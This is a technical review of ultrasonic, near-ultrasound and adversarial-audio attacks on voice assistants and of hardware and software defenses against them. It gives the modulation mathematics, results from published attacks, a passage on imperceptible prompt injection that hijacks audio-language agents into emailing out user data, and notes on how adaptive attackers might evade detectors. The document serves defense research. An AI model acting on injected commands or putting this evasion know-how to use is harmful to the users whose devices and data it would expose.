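# Defenses of voice interfaces against inaudible and adversarial commands

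## How commands people cannot hear reach a voice assistant

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant carry out spoken requests on phones, watches, smart speakers and other devices. They place calls, send messages, open web pages and operate lights or door locks. An assistant acts on the words its software finds in the sound at its microphone. The sound need not come from the owner, or even from a person, and people in the room sometimes do not notice it.

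Two kinds of attack give a voice assistant commands that people do not hear. An inaudible command is a spoken command carried on ultrasound, which is above the human hearing limit of about 20 kHz, or on near-ultrasound just below that limit. People hear nothing, but the microphone records speech. Adversarial audio is sound that an attacker has altered by optimization so that a speech recognizer, the model that turns recorded sound into text, transcribes the attacker's chosen words while people hear something else, such as a song. Inaudible commands exploit a flaw in the microphone circuit, while adversarial audio exploits a flaw in the recognizer, so a defense against one may do nothing against the other.

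### From air to action

A command first passes through the device's hardware. Most phones and wearables have a MEMS microphone (a microphone built on a chip), and *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. Sound pressure bends a thin membrane next to a fixed plate, which changes the electrical capacitance between the two and produces a small voltage that follows the sound. An amplifier increases this voltage. A low-pass filter then removes sound above the audible range by weakening frequencies above a cutoff, usually about 20 kHz (Song and Mittal, 2017, *Inaudible Voice Commands*). Finally, a converter measures the voltage, typically 44,100 or 48,000 times a second, and stores the measurements as numbers. A digital recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate, so even at the higher rate it cannot hold anything above 24 kHz.

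The assistant's software then discards segments too weak to identify and waits for its wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In 2017 any clear voice could wake an Amazon Echo, while Siri responded only if the wake phrase matched its owner's voice. Neither assistant checked whose voice gave the command that followed. The recognizer, often on a company's servers, turns the command into text, and the assistant matches the text to an action. Some newer assistants have no separate transcription step and instead use an audio-language model, a language model that takes sound directly as input and produces a reply or an action.

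In theory, this chain is safe against ultrasound. The microphone's sensitivity is specified for 20 Hz to 20 kHz, the filter removes higher frequencies, and the converter could not store them anyway.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

The weak point is an assumption about the microphone and the amplifier. If both were perfectly linear, their output would be a scaled copy of the input: a 30 kHz tone would come out as a 30 kHz tone, and the filter would remove it. Real circuits have a nonlinearity, which means that the output contains the square of the input as well as the input itself. With s(t) for the incoming sound,

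output = A₁·s(t) + A₂·s(t)²

where A₁ and A₂ are the strengths of the two terms. Cubes and higher powers also occur but are much weaker. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, add that the square matters mainly for sound that is both very high in frequency and powerful, which is why ordinary recordings do not suffer from it.

When two tones enter together, squaring creates new frequencies. The square contains the product of the tones, which is equivalent to a tone at the sum of their frequencies plus a tone at the difference. In Song and Mittal's example, tones of 25 and 30 kHz produce a new tone at 5 kHz. The filter removes the other products (50, 55 and 60 kHz), which are far above its cutoff. The recording therefore contains a 5 kHz tone that nobody in the room heard.

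A voice works the same way. The attacker takes a recorded or synthesized command m(t), scaled to stay between −1 and 1, and uses it to vary the strength of a carrier, a steady high-frequency tone at frequency f. This is amplitude modulation, the method of AM radio. The sound that leaves the attacker's loudspeaker is

s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft)

All of its energy lies close to f. The linear term A₁·s(t) stays there, and the filter removes it. The squared term behaves differently. Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½·cos(2x),

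s(t)² = ½(1 + m(t))² + ½(1 + m(t))²·cos(4πft)

The second part sits around 2f, and the filter removes that too. The first part no longer contains the carrier. Multiplied out, it leaves

A₂·(½ + m(t) + ½·m(t)²)

The ½ is a constant voltage and makes no sound. The m(t) is the attacker's command, back at the frequencies of ordinary speech. The microphone has accidentally demodulated the signal, meaning that it has recovered the voice from the carrier, as a radio receiver is designed to do. The remaining term, m(t)²/2, is distortion. Because m(t) never exceeds 1 in size, the distortion is at most half as large as the command at any moment, and much of it is at frequencies below the speech, where it does little harm to recognition.

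The carrier frequency must be high enough to keep the whole transmission inaudible. Modulation spreads the signal below the carrier by the width of the voice band, so a command with frequencies up to 6 kHz needs a carrier above 26 kHz.

The low-pass filter doesn't stop the command because the membrane and the amplifier demodulate the signal before it reaches the filter. The command then occupies the same frequencies as the owner's voice, so a filter that removed it would also remove the owner's voice. The filter also helps the attacker by removing the carrier, the clearest evidence that the sound was ultrasonic. According to *MetaGuardian* (2025), a paper on shielding microphones with acoustic materials, a filter placed before the amplifier reduces such attacks but is hard to fit to commercial microphones.

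Power limits the attacker. Because A₂ is small, the ultrasound must be loud. But loudspeakers are also nonlinear, and a single speaker driven hard enough starts to demodulate the command itself, making it audible to people in the room. Roy and colleagues got around this by splitting the voice into frequency bands and playing them from separate elements of a 61-speaker array. Their attack reached about 25 feet (7.6 m), though closed doors and windows stopped it.

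### The DolphinAttack demonstration

Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, first tested whether microphones alone could demodulate the signal. They modulated a 2 kHz tone onto a 20 kHz carrier, played it to two types of microphone, and found the 2 kHz tone in the output of both. They then tested 16 product models, including phones, an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car, which between them ran seven speech recognition systems. Most tests used a signal generator and a wide-band ultrasonic speaker in a laboratory with background noise of about 55 dB. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the system recognized every word correctly.

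Nearly all of the inaudible commands succeeded. The researchers made Siri start a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode through Google Now (the forerunner of Google Assistant) and manipulated the navigation system of an Audi. The commands failed on an iPhone 6 Plus, though an inaudible "Hey Siri" still woke the phone from 2 cm. The range varied widely on other devices. It reached 165 cm for an Amazon Echo and 175 cm for an iPhone 4s, but only 7.5 cm for commands to an iPhone 5s, which also ran Siri. The researchers attributed this variation mainly to differences in the devices' audio hardware.

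Siri's voice matching was a modest obstacle. The team trained Siri on one synthetic voice and tried 89 others. Of these, 35 (39%) woke the assistant, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake. Noise was a bigger obstacle. "Turn on airplane mode" worked on the watch every time at office noise levels, 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels. A portable version of the attack, built from a smartphone and less than $3 of extra parts, worked from up to 27 cm away.

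These conditions favored the attack because the device faced the speaker, the ultrasound measured 125 dB at 10 cm, and in the tests of commands a person had already woken the assistant by hand. But Song and Mittal, working independently at Princeton with their own equipment, succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts on an Android phone at 3 m and in 40 of 50 on an Echo at 2 m. Newer hardware still has the flaw. *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used near-ultrasound from ordinary loudspeakers to get prompts through an iPhone 14 Pro's microphone to several large language models. Zhang and colleagues also sketched remedies, including microphones that suppress ultrasound and a classifier that detects demodulated speech.

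### Adversarial audio

Adversarial audio exploits the recognizer's model, so it needs neither ultrasound nor a flaw in the microphone. The recognizer treats a sound clip as a long list of numbers and outputs the text its model scores highest for that list. The attacker starts with a harmless clip x, picks a target sentence, and searches for a clip x* that the recognizer transcribes as the target. The change must stay under a limit, ‖x − x*‖ < ε, chosen so that people notice little or nothing. The search usually uses gradient descent. A program calculates how a tiny change to each number would affect the target's score, adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that score, and repeats until the recognizer outputs the target. *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?* (Kingsley, 2026) summarizes a 2018 experiment by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. They showed that they could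 take any clip and produce a version more than 99.9% similar that DeepSpeech, Mozilla's recognizer, transcribed as any phrase they chose.

That experiment fed files straight into a model whose inner workings the attackers knew. Both advantages are hard to get in practice. Sound from a loudspeaker loses energy and picks up echoes on its way to the microphone, and Protopopov (2026) points out in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that alterations strong enough to still work after this are typically audible. Makers of commercial assistants keep their models private, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient from repeated queries, often a thousand or more. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried six published techniques on commercial systems, including Siri, Google Assistant and Samsung's Bixby, in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven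 Voice Attacks*. The systems resisted the attacks better than the literature had suggested.

Audio-language models have since made the attack more worrying, because they can act on their input and many developers publish their models' weights. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues hijacked 13 such models with average success rates of 79 to 96%. They also got commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft to take unauthorized actions, such as emailing out a user's data. In an IEEE Spectrum report that AI Nexus Daily reposted as *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), the computer scientist Eugene Bagdasarian cautioned that compression and other processing could weaken such signals in real use.

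Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on real products, but there is no documented case of anyone using a hidden command against a victim. In a November 2026 newsletter, the most recent account though hardly an authoritative one, Kingsley found that the documented uses of inaudible sound on the public were advertising beacons, which let phone apps track what people watch and where they shop. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), is labeled "AI Incident", but software assigned the label and the event was a research demonstration. The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, since a victim of a successful attack may have nothing to report.

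### Where a defense can act

Defenses can act at five points, including before and after the sound is recorded. Before recording, a better microphone or a filter in front of it can keep ultrasound from reaching the nonlinear stage, but this does nothing against adversarial audio, which uses audible frequencies. After recording, software can search the signal for traces of demodulation or optimization, or alter the signal to try to disrupt the attack.

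Adversarial audio is often fragile, so a defense can also transcribe a recording twice, for example before and after altering it slightly, and flag it if the transcripts differ. Inaudible commands should be much harder to catch this way, because they reach the recognizer as fairly clear speech.

A defense can also check the source of the sound. A liveness check tests whether the sound came from a human mouth or a loudspeaker, and a presence check uses a sensor other than the assistant's microphone to verify that a person is there and speaking. Neither check depends on which technique the attacker used, but both may reject people with a legitimate reason to play a command through a speaker. Finally, the assistant can guard the action itself by asking the user to confirm before it unlocks a door or sends money.

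### Attackers and error rates

A defense's test results depend heavily on the type of attacker used. A naive attacker does not know about the defense or does not adjust to it, while an adaptive attacker knows how it works and designs the attack to pass it. For example, a detector might reject every recording that contains a faint hum produced by one attack tool. It would catch every naive attack made with that tool, but an adaptive attacker could get past it by filtering out the hum. A high score against naive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense will stop an adaptive attacker, and many defenses have been tested only against naive attacks.

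The scores themselves come in a few standard forms. Most detectors give each recording a number for how suspicious it is and reject everything above a threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine commands that the defense rejects, and the miss rate is the share of attacks that it accepts. (Some researchers, Roy and colleagues among them, write "false rejection rate" and "false acceptance rate".) Take ten genuine commands with suspicion scores of 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 24, 30, 47, 58 and 66, and ten attacks with scores of 35, 42, 53, 62, 71, 76, 80, 85, 90 and 95. The two groups overlap, so no threshold gets everything right:

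| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 30% | 0% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% |
| 70 | 0% | 40% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two columns are equal, here 20%. It is useful for comparing detectors, but a manufacturer would rarely choose that threshold. At a 20% false alarm rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have four wrongly refused each day. Even at 1%, it would have one wrongly refused every five days, though it would probably never be attacked.

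AUC (area under the curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine command, so random guessing gives 50%. In the example, the attack has the higher score in 91 of the 100 possible pairs of an attack and a genuine command, so the AUC is 91%.

Defenses that compare transcripts often measure the difference with the character error rate (CER), which is the number of character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the reference transcript. If the reference is "call mom" and the second transcript is "call tom", one of eight characters (including the space) has changed, so the CER is 12.5%. A defense can use the CER as its suspicion score, but its designers must still choose a threshold, as with any other detector.

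## Keeping ultrasound out of the microphone

Hardware defenses aim to stop the microphone from responding to ultrasound, so that inaudible commands never reach the recording and the assistant does not have to detect them. Unlike detectors, these defenses may make the microphone less sensitive, lower the quality of recordings or add parts to the device.

### Covering the microphone port

Sound enters a phone through a small hole in the casing. *MetaGuardian* describes a cover for this hole, made of 3D-printed resin with hollow chambers inside. It clips onto a phone or sits on top of a smart speaker, and it needs no power or software. Each chamber works like a bottle that hums when someone blows across its neck. The air inside resonates at one frequency and absorbs sound close to it. For a chamber of depth h with a neck of radius r, that frequency is

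f = v / (4(h + r))

where v is the speed of sound, 343 m/s. To absorb 25 kHz, h and r must add up to about 3.4 mm.

Attackers can use carriers from 16 to 40 kHz, but a single chamber absorbs a band only 1 to 2 kHz wide, so covering the whole range would take about 13 separate chambers. The researchers covered it with three chambers, 2, 3.2 and 4.8 mm deep, by placing them in a row 0.1 mm apart. At that distance, the vibrating air in one chamber affects its neighbors, which makes each chamber's band nearly four times as wide. In simulations, the three chambers let through less than 15% of the ultrasound, while side channels let ordinary speech pass.

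The team tested the cover on nine devices, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot, with carriers of 18, 25 and 40 kHz. It stopped every attempt at the longest ranges reported in earlier research (3.8 to 19.8 m) and more than 93% at 0.5 m, where the ultrasound is stronger. Even a 7% miss rate matters if the attacker can keep trying, since ten independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success. The team argues that ultrasonic equipment is hard to hide at such short range, which is a fair point for high carriers, but ordinary loudspeakers can play an 18 kHz carrier.

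The cover did not interfere with normal use in these tests, where the devices recognized every command from a synthesized voice and from 20 volunteers. The cover also contains a folded channel 28.5 mm long, which amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz. The researchers chose this band because attackers often hide their alterations there, while speech depends on it less. With the channel in place, more than 97% of adversarial attacks failed at 0.1 m, but these were naive attacks that earlier teams designed for uncovered microphones. The design files are public, so an adaptive attacker could print a cover, measure its effect on sound and include that effect in the optimization, though nobody has reported trying this.

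The researchers acknowledge that a cover with fixed bands is ineffective against an attacker who changes frequency. The attacker could use a carrier above 40 kHz, since Zhang and colleagues got commands into an iPhone 4s with carriers of up to 42 kHz. The phone cover is also bulky, at 40 × 25 × 15 mm, and it blocks the ultrasound that some devices use to detect nearby objects or hand gestures. A manufacturer could reduce the bulk by building the chambers into the casing, but they would still block that ultrasound.

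### Changing the diaphragm, filter or amplifier

The microphone's membrane, or diaphragm, sits behind the port. The University of Illinois patent *Causing microphones to detect inaudible sounds and defense against inaudible attacks* explains that the attack works only if the diaphragm vibrates at the attacker's frequencies. Otherwise, the later circuits have no ultrasound to turn into speech. In 2017, most MEMS microphones in phones let ultrasound in, according to Zhang and colleagues, who proposed a microphone that suppresses ultrasound but did not build it.

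Another option is to filter the signal between the diaphragm and the amplifier. *MetaGuardian* lists several obstacles. Manufacturers seal their microphones in proprietary chips, circuits differ from device to device, and an external filter needs its own sensor and power supply. These are mostly obstacles to upgrading existing devices, and a company designing a new microphone could avoid them.

Such a filter may not act early enough. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, treat the amplifier as the source of the nonlinearity. If that is right, a filter in front of the amplifier should work. But Zhang and colleagues found the demodulated tone in the signal before it reached the preamplifier. A filter after the diaphragm cannot remove speech that the diaphragm stage has already produced. Neither team measured how much each stage contributes.

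The hardware differences in the DolphinAttack tests affected which carriers worked as well as how far away the attack succeeded. The distances here are the greatest at which an already awake assistant recognized a command:

| Phone | Carriers that worked | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 20–42 kHz | 175 cm |
| Galaxy S6 Edge | 20–38 kHz | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 21 and 24–29 kHz | 18 cm |
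| LG Nexus 5X | 30.7 kHz only | 6 cm |
| iPhone 6s | 26 kHz only | 4 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | none | no command recognized |

Zhang and colleagues cited the iPhone 6 Plus as having a microphone that resists inaudible commands, but did not explain why it did. To find the reason, Xia and colleagues later played an 18 kHz tone to an iPhone 6 Plus and an iPhone X at levels from 60 to 130 dB and compared the recorded strength. The iPhone X became nonlinear at 73 dB, while the iPhone 6 Plus stayed linear up to 115 dB. Ultrasound from a typical attack arrives at 75 to 80 dB, which is enough to exploit the iPhone X but not the iPhone 6 Plus. The 115 dB limit also explains why Zhang and colleagues, whose equipment produced about 125 dB, could still wake the iPhone 6 Plus from 2 cm.

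The researchers attribute the difference to the amplifier's gain, or how much it strengthens the signal. An amplifier distorts when its output approaches the highest voltage it can produce. The amplifier in the iPhone 6 Plus has lower gain, so its output stays well below that limit.

Low gain also weakens the owner's voice. Xia and colleagues played "Hey Siri, turn down the volume" at 40 dB to imitate a soft voice. From 20 cm, the iPhone 6 Plus woke 90% of the time but never recognized the command, and from 50 cm it woke only 10% of the time. The iPhone X and XR succeeded every time at both distances. They suspect that Apple raised the gain in later models for this reason, and they advise against low gain as a defense. Most people speak louder than 40 dB, so the test exaggerates the everyday problem, but people also expect an assistant to work from across a room. An amplifier with high gain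 and a higher distortion limit might avoid the trade-off, but neither team tested one.

### Subtracting the injected command

Zhang and colleagues proposed a circuit to remove the attacker's command if ultrasound does get into the microphone. It would sit before the low-pass filter, where the ultrasound is still present. The circuit would detect ultrasound that appears to be amplitude-modulated and demodulate it to get a copy of the command, m(t). It would then adjust the copy's strength and subtract it from the microphone signal. The owner's speech should pass through unchanged because it has no matching ultrasonic signal.

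The difficulty is getting the strength right. The nonlinearity puts A₂·(m(t) + ½·m(t)²) into the recording. If the circuit subtracts g·m(t), what remains is

(A₂ − g)·m(t) + ½·A₂·m(t)²

If g is 10% too small, a tenth of the command's amplitude remains. The command is then 20 dB quieter, but a recognizer might still understand it if the attack was loud. The right value of g also changes with the device and the carrier frequency, so the circuit would have to adjust it continuously. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing the idea.

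The chip company Cirrus Logic has patented a related method in *Detecting unwanted audio signal components by comparing signals processed with differing linearity*. The device sends two microphone signals through separate processing paths, one more linear than the other, and compares the results. Ordinary speech should come out of both paths nearly the same, but speech that nonlinearity creates within the paths should be stronger in the less linear one.

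### Commands just below 20 kHz

All of these designs become harder to use if the attacker's signal lies just below 20 kHz. Zhang and colleagues ruled out such carriers in 2017. They pointed out that children can hear sound between 18 and 20 kHz. They also expected the attack to fail because the low-pass filter would leave the carrier in the recording, where it would confuse the recognizer.

In 2023, Xia and colleagues demonstrated NUIT, an attack that uses near-ultrasound from 16 to 22 kHz. Assistants ignore whatever remains of this signal in the recording because it is far above the frequencies of speech. Ordinary loudspeakers can play near-ultrasound, so an attacker can hide a command in an app, a website or a video, and the victim's own device will play it.

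The main technical problem was to fit a command into so narrow a band. With ordinary amplitude modulation, a carrier at 16 kHz and a voice band 6 kHz wide, part of the signal would fall between 10 and 16 kHz, where people could hear it. Xia and colleagues therefore used single-sideband modulation, which keeps only the part above the carrier:

s(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πft) − m̂(t)·sin(2πft)

Here m̂(t) is the command with each of its frequencies shifted by a quarter of a cycle. When the microphone squares this signal, the low-frequency part, apart from a constant, is again the command plus some distortion:

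m(t) + ½·(m(t)² + m̂(t)²)

The attack worked on 16 of 17 device models when the sound came from another device, and on 10 when it came from the target's own speaker. The iPhone 6 Plus again resisted both versions. Range depended on the speaker. A MacBook Pro could control a Dell laptop from 3.1 m, while a phone usually had to be within 10 cm of its target.

A filter that starts at 20 kHz lets most of this signal through. Starting it at 16 kHz would stop the signal, but would also remove the top fifth of the range that microphones are meant to record, and weaken some sound below 16 kHz because real filters take effect gradually. That would be acceptable in a smart speaker that only listens for commands, because the assistants in the NUIT tests needed voice frequencies only up to 4 or 6 kHz. But phones and laptops use the same microphones for music, video and high-quality calls. Many adults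 would barely notice the loss, though younger listeners might. *MetaGuardian* blocks this band and reports that commands still work, but its tests did not cover the quality of recorded music.

Weak filtering may not be enough. When Xia and colleagues stored their attack as an MP3 file, a format that discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, it no longer worked on Siri. It still worked on Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana, whose wake words need a narrower band of frequencies.

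Xia and colleagues proposed a software defense instead that uses the part of the attack that the low-pass filter fails to remove. The software splits the recording at 16 kHz. It squares the upper part to imitate what the microphone did to the attack, then compares the result with the lower part in 40-millisecond windows. If their correlation is above 0.55, the speech probably came from the near-ultrasound, and the software reports an attack. In a genuine command, the upper part has no such relationship to the speech.

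The researchers tested the detector on 300 recordings of wake words made with an iPhone XR, 100 from a person and 200 from NUIT attacks. It had no false alarms or misses, but with only 100 genuine recordings, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. They ran the detector as a simulation because commercial assistants do not let outsiders add software at this level. They argue that an attacker cannot reduce the match, since the command comes from squaring the near-ultrasound. That reasoning is sound for a simple attack, but they did not test an adaptive attacker, or recordings in which music or other speech might obscure the match.

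This detector also works only if the recording contains the near-ultrasound. An attacker with an ultrasonic speaker could use a 30 kHz carrier, which the microphone's filter removes. The method would therefore work best alongside hardware that blocks everything above 20 kHz. *The NUIT Attack Uses Near-Ultrasound Audio to Silently Command Your Voice Assistant*, an article on the technology site Hackster.io, reports that Chen, one of the NUIT researchers, advises users to use headphones so that the speaker does not play the attack aloud.

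### Emitting ultrasound as a defense

A device can also emit its own ultrasound to disrupt an attack while keeping the assistant working. Many detectors instead respond to an attack by switching off the microphone or the assistant, which would let an attacker disable the assistant at will.

*Canceling Inaudible Voice Commands Against Voice Control Systems* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2019) describes AIC, a system that uses extra ultrasonic speakers to emit a guard signal that lets it cancel the injected command. Suppose the attacker's carrier is at 28 kHz and the device emits a steady tone at 40 kHz. The microphone's nonlinearity multiplies the two, which produces a second copy of the command around their difference, 12 kHz. If the command is 4 kHz wide, this copy lies between 8 and 16 kHz, above most speech but low enough for the microphone to record. Software can then use it as a reference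 for removing the command from the speech band. The owner's voice leaves no such copy, because multiplying it by the tone moves it to around 40 kHz, where the low-pass filter removes it.

The copy falls at a convenient frequency only for some carriers, so a defense that worked exactly this way would need several tones or have to adjust its tone to the attack. *MetaGuardian* credits AIC with a success rate above 90%, but objects that AIC's speaker array is bulky and uses a lot of power. Xia and colleagues rate AIC as hard to evade, though they did not try to evade it. They reject it because most devices lack the extra speakers.

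*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids that objection by using the phone's own speaker, which continuously plays a quiet disturbance on an 18 kHz carrier. When an inaudible command arrives, the two signals mix in the microphone, and the disturbance enters the speech band along with the command. Without an attack, the disturbance remains faint high-frequency noise that does not affect speech recognition.

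The researchers optimized the disturbance much as attackers optimize adversarial audio. They took recordings of commands, shifted them randomly in time, placed them on various carriers and simulated the microphone's nonlinearity. They then adjusted the disturbance until the recognizer's transcripts had a CER above 70%, while keeping its strength below a limit. The random shifts matter because the defender cannot know when an attack will begin.

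SUAD blocked more than 98% of attempts to wake an assistant from 50 cm with each of three attacks: DolphinAttack, an earlier attack that sends ultrasound through a tabletop, and the researchers' improved version of that tabletop attack. The rate stayed above 98% in another test with 100 attempts at each carrier frequency. Changing the delay between the disturbance and the attack made little difference. The researchers played genuine wake commands 100 times while an attack and the defense were both running, and found no effect on the assistant's response.

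These are strong results, but the attackers were naive. The mathematics of the mixing suggests what an adaptive attacker might try. Let a be the strength of the attack, f its carrier frequency in kHz and d(t) the disturbance. Leaving out distortion and the constant A₂, squaring puts the following into the recording:

a²·m(t) + a·d(t)·cos(2π(f − 18)t) + ½·d(t)²

with t in milliseconds. If the attacker doubles a, the command becomes four times as strong but the main disturbance only twice as strong, so a louder attack has an advantage. The disturbance also arrives shifted upward by f − 18 kHz. With a 40 kHz carrier it would be centered on 22 kHz, far above speech. The measured rates do not show this second weakness, since they rose slightly with the carrier frequency. Liu and colleagues suggest that low-frequency attacks suffer less distortion as they pass through a table. Their results leave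 open how well the defense would do against an attacker who combined high power with a carrier chosen to avoid the disturbance.

The phone may interfere with SUAD's disturbance signal. Xia and colleagues found that Siri and Google Assistant mute the device's speaker about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds after the wake word, so that its sound does not drown out the user. This would also silence the disturbance, so an attacker could wait until the owner had woken the assistant and then inject a command. A manufacturer could exempt the disturbance from muting, but someone who installed SUAD as an app might not be able to. Some speakers are also weak at high frequencies. The LG V35 phone's speaker was too weak above 16 kHz to play NUIT attacks, so it would probably play SUAD's signal poorly too.

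A signal emitted constantly could disturb people and animals that can hear it. Children can hear 18 kHz, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues avoided it for their attacks. A higher frequency would help older children but might not help infants or pets, which can partly hear the band from 20 to 24 kHz, according to the University of Illinois patent. Liu and colleagues address only the concern about power, arguing that the signal can be weak because the speaker is so close to the microphone. A signal that plays all day in a home or classroom would need listening tests with children and animals and measurements of battery use, but they report neither.

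### Evidence from products

At least one audio-chip maker, Cirrus Logic, has patented a defense. It applied in October 2018, a year after the DolphinAttack paper, and the US patent office granted *Robustness of speech processing system against ultrasound and dolphin attacks* (Lesso, 2020) in November 2020. The University of Illinois, which does not make phones or microphones, also holds a patent, *Causing a voice enabled device to defend against inaudible signal attacks* (Roy, Roy Choudhury and Al Hassanieh, 2022).

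A patent shows that a company wanted to protect an idea, not that it sells a product using it. Neither these patents nor the research papers identify a phone or microphone that shipped with ultrasound rejection as a security feature. Some manufacturers may have improved their microphones without announcing it, and component datasheets could reveal this. The iPhone 6 Plus resisted most attacks, but nothing suggests Apple intended this, and later iPhones were vulnerable again.

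Recent tests suggest that any improvements have been limited. *MetaGuardian* lists all nine of its test devices, from five manufacturers, as vulnerable when uncovered to attacks with carriers of 18, 25 and 40 kHz. Liu and colleagues sent ultrasound through a table to wake assistants on six phones, including a Samsung Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, with a median success rate above 89.8%.

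## Finding traces of ultrasound in the recording (LipRead)

When ultrasound gets into the microphone, software can search the recording for signs of it. The low-pass filter has usually removed the carrier by then, so any signs must be in the audible band with the command. Roy and colleagues point out that new hardware, a second microphone built for ultrasound, could easily detect the attack in the air. A software detector is harder to design, but manufacturers could send it to the phones and speakers people already own.

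### The DolphinAttack classifier

Zhang and colleagues built a small detector to show that the idea was feasible. They compared a synthesized voice clip with two recordings of it, one played aloud and one injected on a 25 kHz carrier. The injected version differed from the other two between 500 and 1000 Hz. The researchers did not explain the difference, but it suggested that a program could learn to tell injected speech from ordinary speech.

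They used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labeled examples to separate two groups with the widest possible gap. The program used 15 features of each recording's waveform and frequencies, but the researchers did not say which ones. They made two recordings of each of 12 synthetic voices saying "Hey Siri", one with the voice played aloud and one with it injected by ultrasound. They trained the classifier on 10 of the 24 recordings, and it correctly labeled the other 14, seven of each type.

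The sample is too small to give a reliable error rate. A classifier that missed a third of all attacks would still catch seven out of seven about 6% of the time. All the recordings also contained the same phrase, and no human spoke it.

The classifier might not work on other devices or carriers either. When Zhang and colleagues injected a 400 Hz tone into a Nexus 7 tablet, carriers below 23 kHz produced overtones stronger than the tone itself, so the traces of an attack depend partly on the carrier. The traces also differ between devices. Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this problem with a different kind of detector in *Learning Normality is Enough*.

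### What squaring leaves below 50 Hz

Roy and colleagues published their detector, LipRead, in April 2018, in the same paper as their 61-speaker attack. They wanted to use traces of the nonlinearity itself, so that the detector would not have to learn each device's characteristics.

A microphone records an injected command as A₂·(½ + m(t) + ½·m(t)²) and a genuine one as m(t) plus some noise. Apart from the silent constant, the distortion term, ½·m(t)², distinguishes the attack. In *MicGuard*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this term weak enough to ignore. That is reasonable for judging whether a recognizer will understand the command, but LipRead depends on the term to detect the attack.

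A simple example shows where the distortion goes. Suppose the attacker injects a 150 Hz tone, about the pitch of a low voice, and its loudness swings between silence and full strength four times a second, roughly the rate of syllables in speech:

m(t) = a(t)·cos(2π·150t), where a(t) = ½·(1 + cos(2π·4t))

This signal contains only frequencies between 146 and 154 Hz. Squaring it gives

½·m(t)² = ¼·a(t)² + ¼·a(t)²·cos(2π·300t)

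The second part lies around 300 Hz, where a real voice also has energy, so it is hard to recognize as distortion. The first part no longer contains the 150 Hz tone at all. Multiplied out, it is

¼·a(t)² = 0.094 + 0.125·cos(2π·4t) + 0.031·cos(2π·8t)

Apart from the constant, these are waves at 4 and 8 Hz, far below the frequencies in the injected tone. Their sum rises and falls with the tone's loudness, so the recording contains a rough copy of that loudness at frequencies where a voice should have almost no energy.

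The copy is weak, especially for quiet sounds. For a tone of amplitude a, the low-frequency part has the value a²/4. That is a quarter of the tone's amplitude at full amplitude (a = 1), but only a fortieth at a tenth of full amplitude.

The same thing happens with speech. A voiced sound, such as a vowel, has a fundamental frequency, which is above 50 Hz in human voices, and harmonics at multiples of it. Because the voice constantly changes, each harmonic fills a band about 20 Hz wide instead of a single frequency. Squaring produces the differences between the frequencies in each band, and these lie between 0 and 20 Hz. Every harmonic adds energy to this same range. In a genuine recording, the range contains mostly noise from the room and the circuits, which is unrelated to the voice.

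LipRead needs a device that records these low frequencies. If other software removes low rumble before LipRead checks the recording, it will also remove much of the evidence.

### Three features

Roy and colleagues tried the simplest test, which is to reject any recording with too much energy below 50 Hz. Fans, air conditioners and wind also produce energy in this range and caused false alarms, while quiet attacks left too little to stand out.

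The researchers also abandoned several other ideas. One was to reconstruct the m(t) that would have produced the recording and check whether the recognizer transcribed both the same way. This could not expose an attack, because the reconstructed signal is a cleaner version of the same command. Another was to estimate which directions the sound came from. This reliably revealed attacks from several speakers more than 2 cm apart, but a short-range attacker needs only one speaker. They also tried comparing loudness between microphones, which would not work on devices with only one or two.

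LipRead instead combines the power below 50 Hz with two other features. On its own, this power is a useful but unreliable sign of injected speech. In the researchers' measurements, it rose with the loudness of injected speech but stayed nearly flat as genuine speech got louder.

The correlation feature tests whether the low-frequency energy follows the voice. The software tracks the voice's fundamental frequency through the recording and measures the power in a band of about 20 Hz around it, along with the power below 20 Hz. It discards the moments when the fundamental is weaker than its average, since noise would dominate there, and joins the remaining moments together. It then calculates the correlation coefficient between the two power curves, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is near 1 when the curves rise and fall together. A fan may add a lot of low-frequency power, but that power should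 not rise and fall with the voice.

The third feature, amplitude skew, comes from the fact that a square is never negative. In a genuine recording, the waveform should swing about equally far above and below zero. In an attack, the distortion pushes the peaks up and makes the troughs shallower. For a steady tone at full amplitude, the recording without its constant part is

cos(2πft) + ¼·cos(4πft)

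This reaches 1.25 at its highest point and −0.75 at its lowest, a ratio of about 1.67. A genuine tone would have a ratio of 1. LipRead calculates the ratio from the average of the top 10% of amplitudes, so that a single click does not determine it. Attacks and genuine commands still had similar values on this feature, and Roy and colleagues use it only with the other two.

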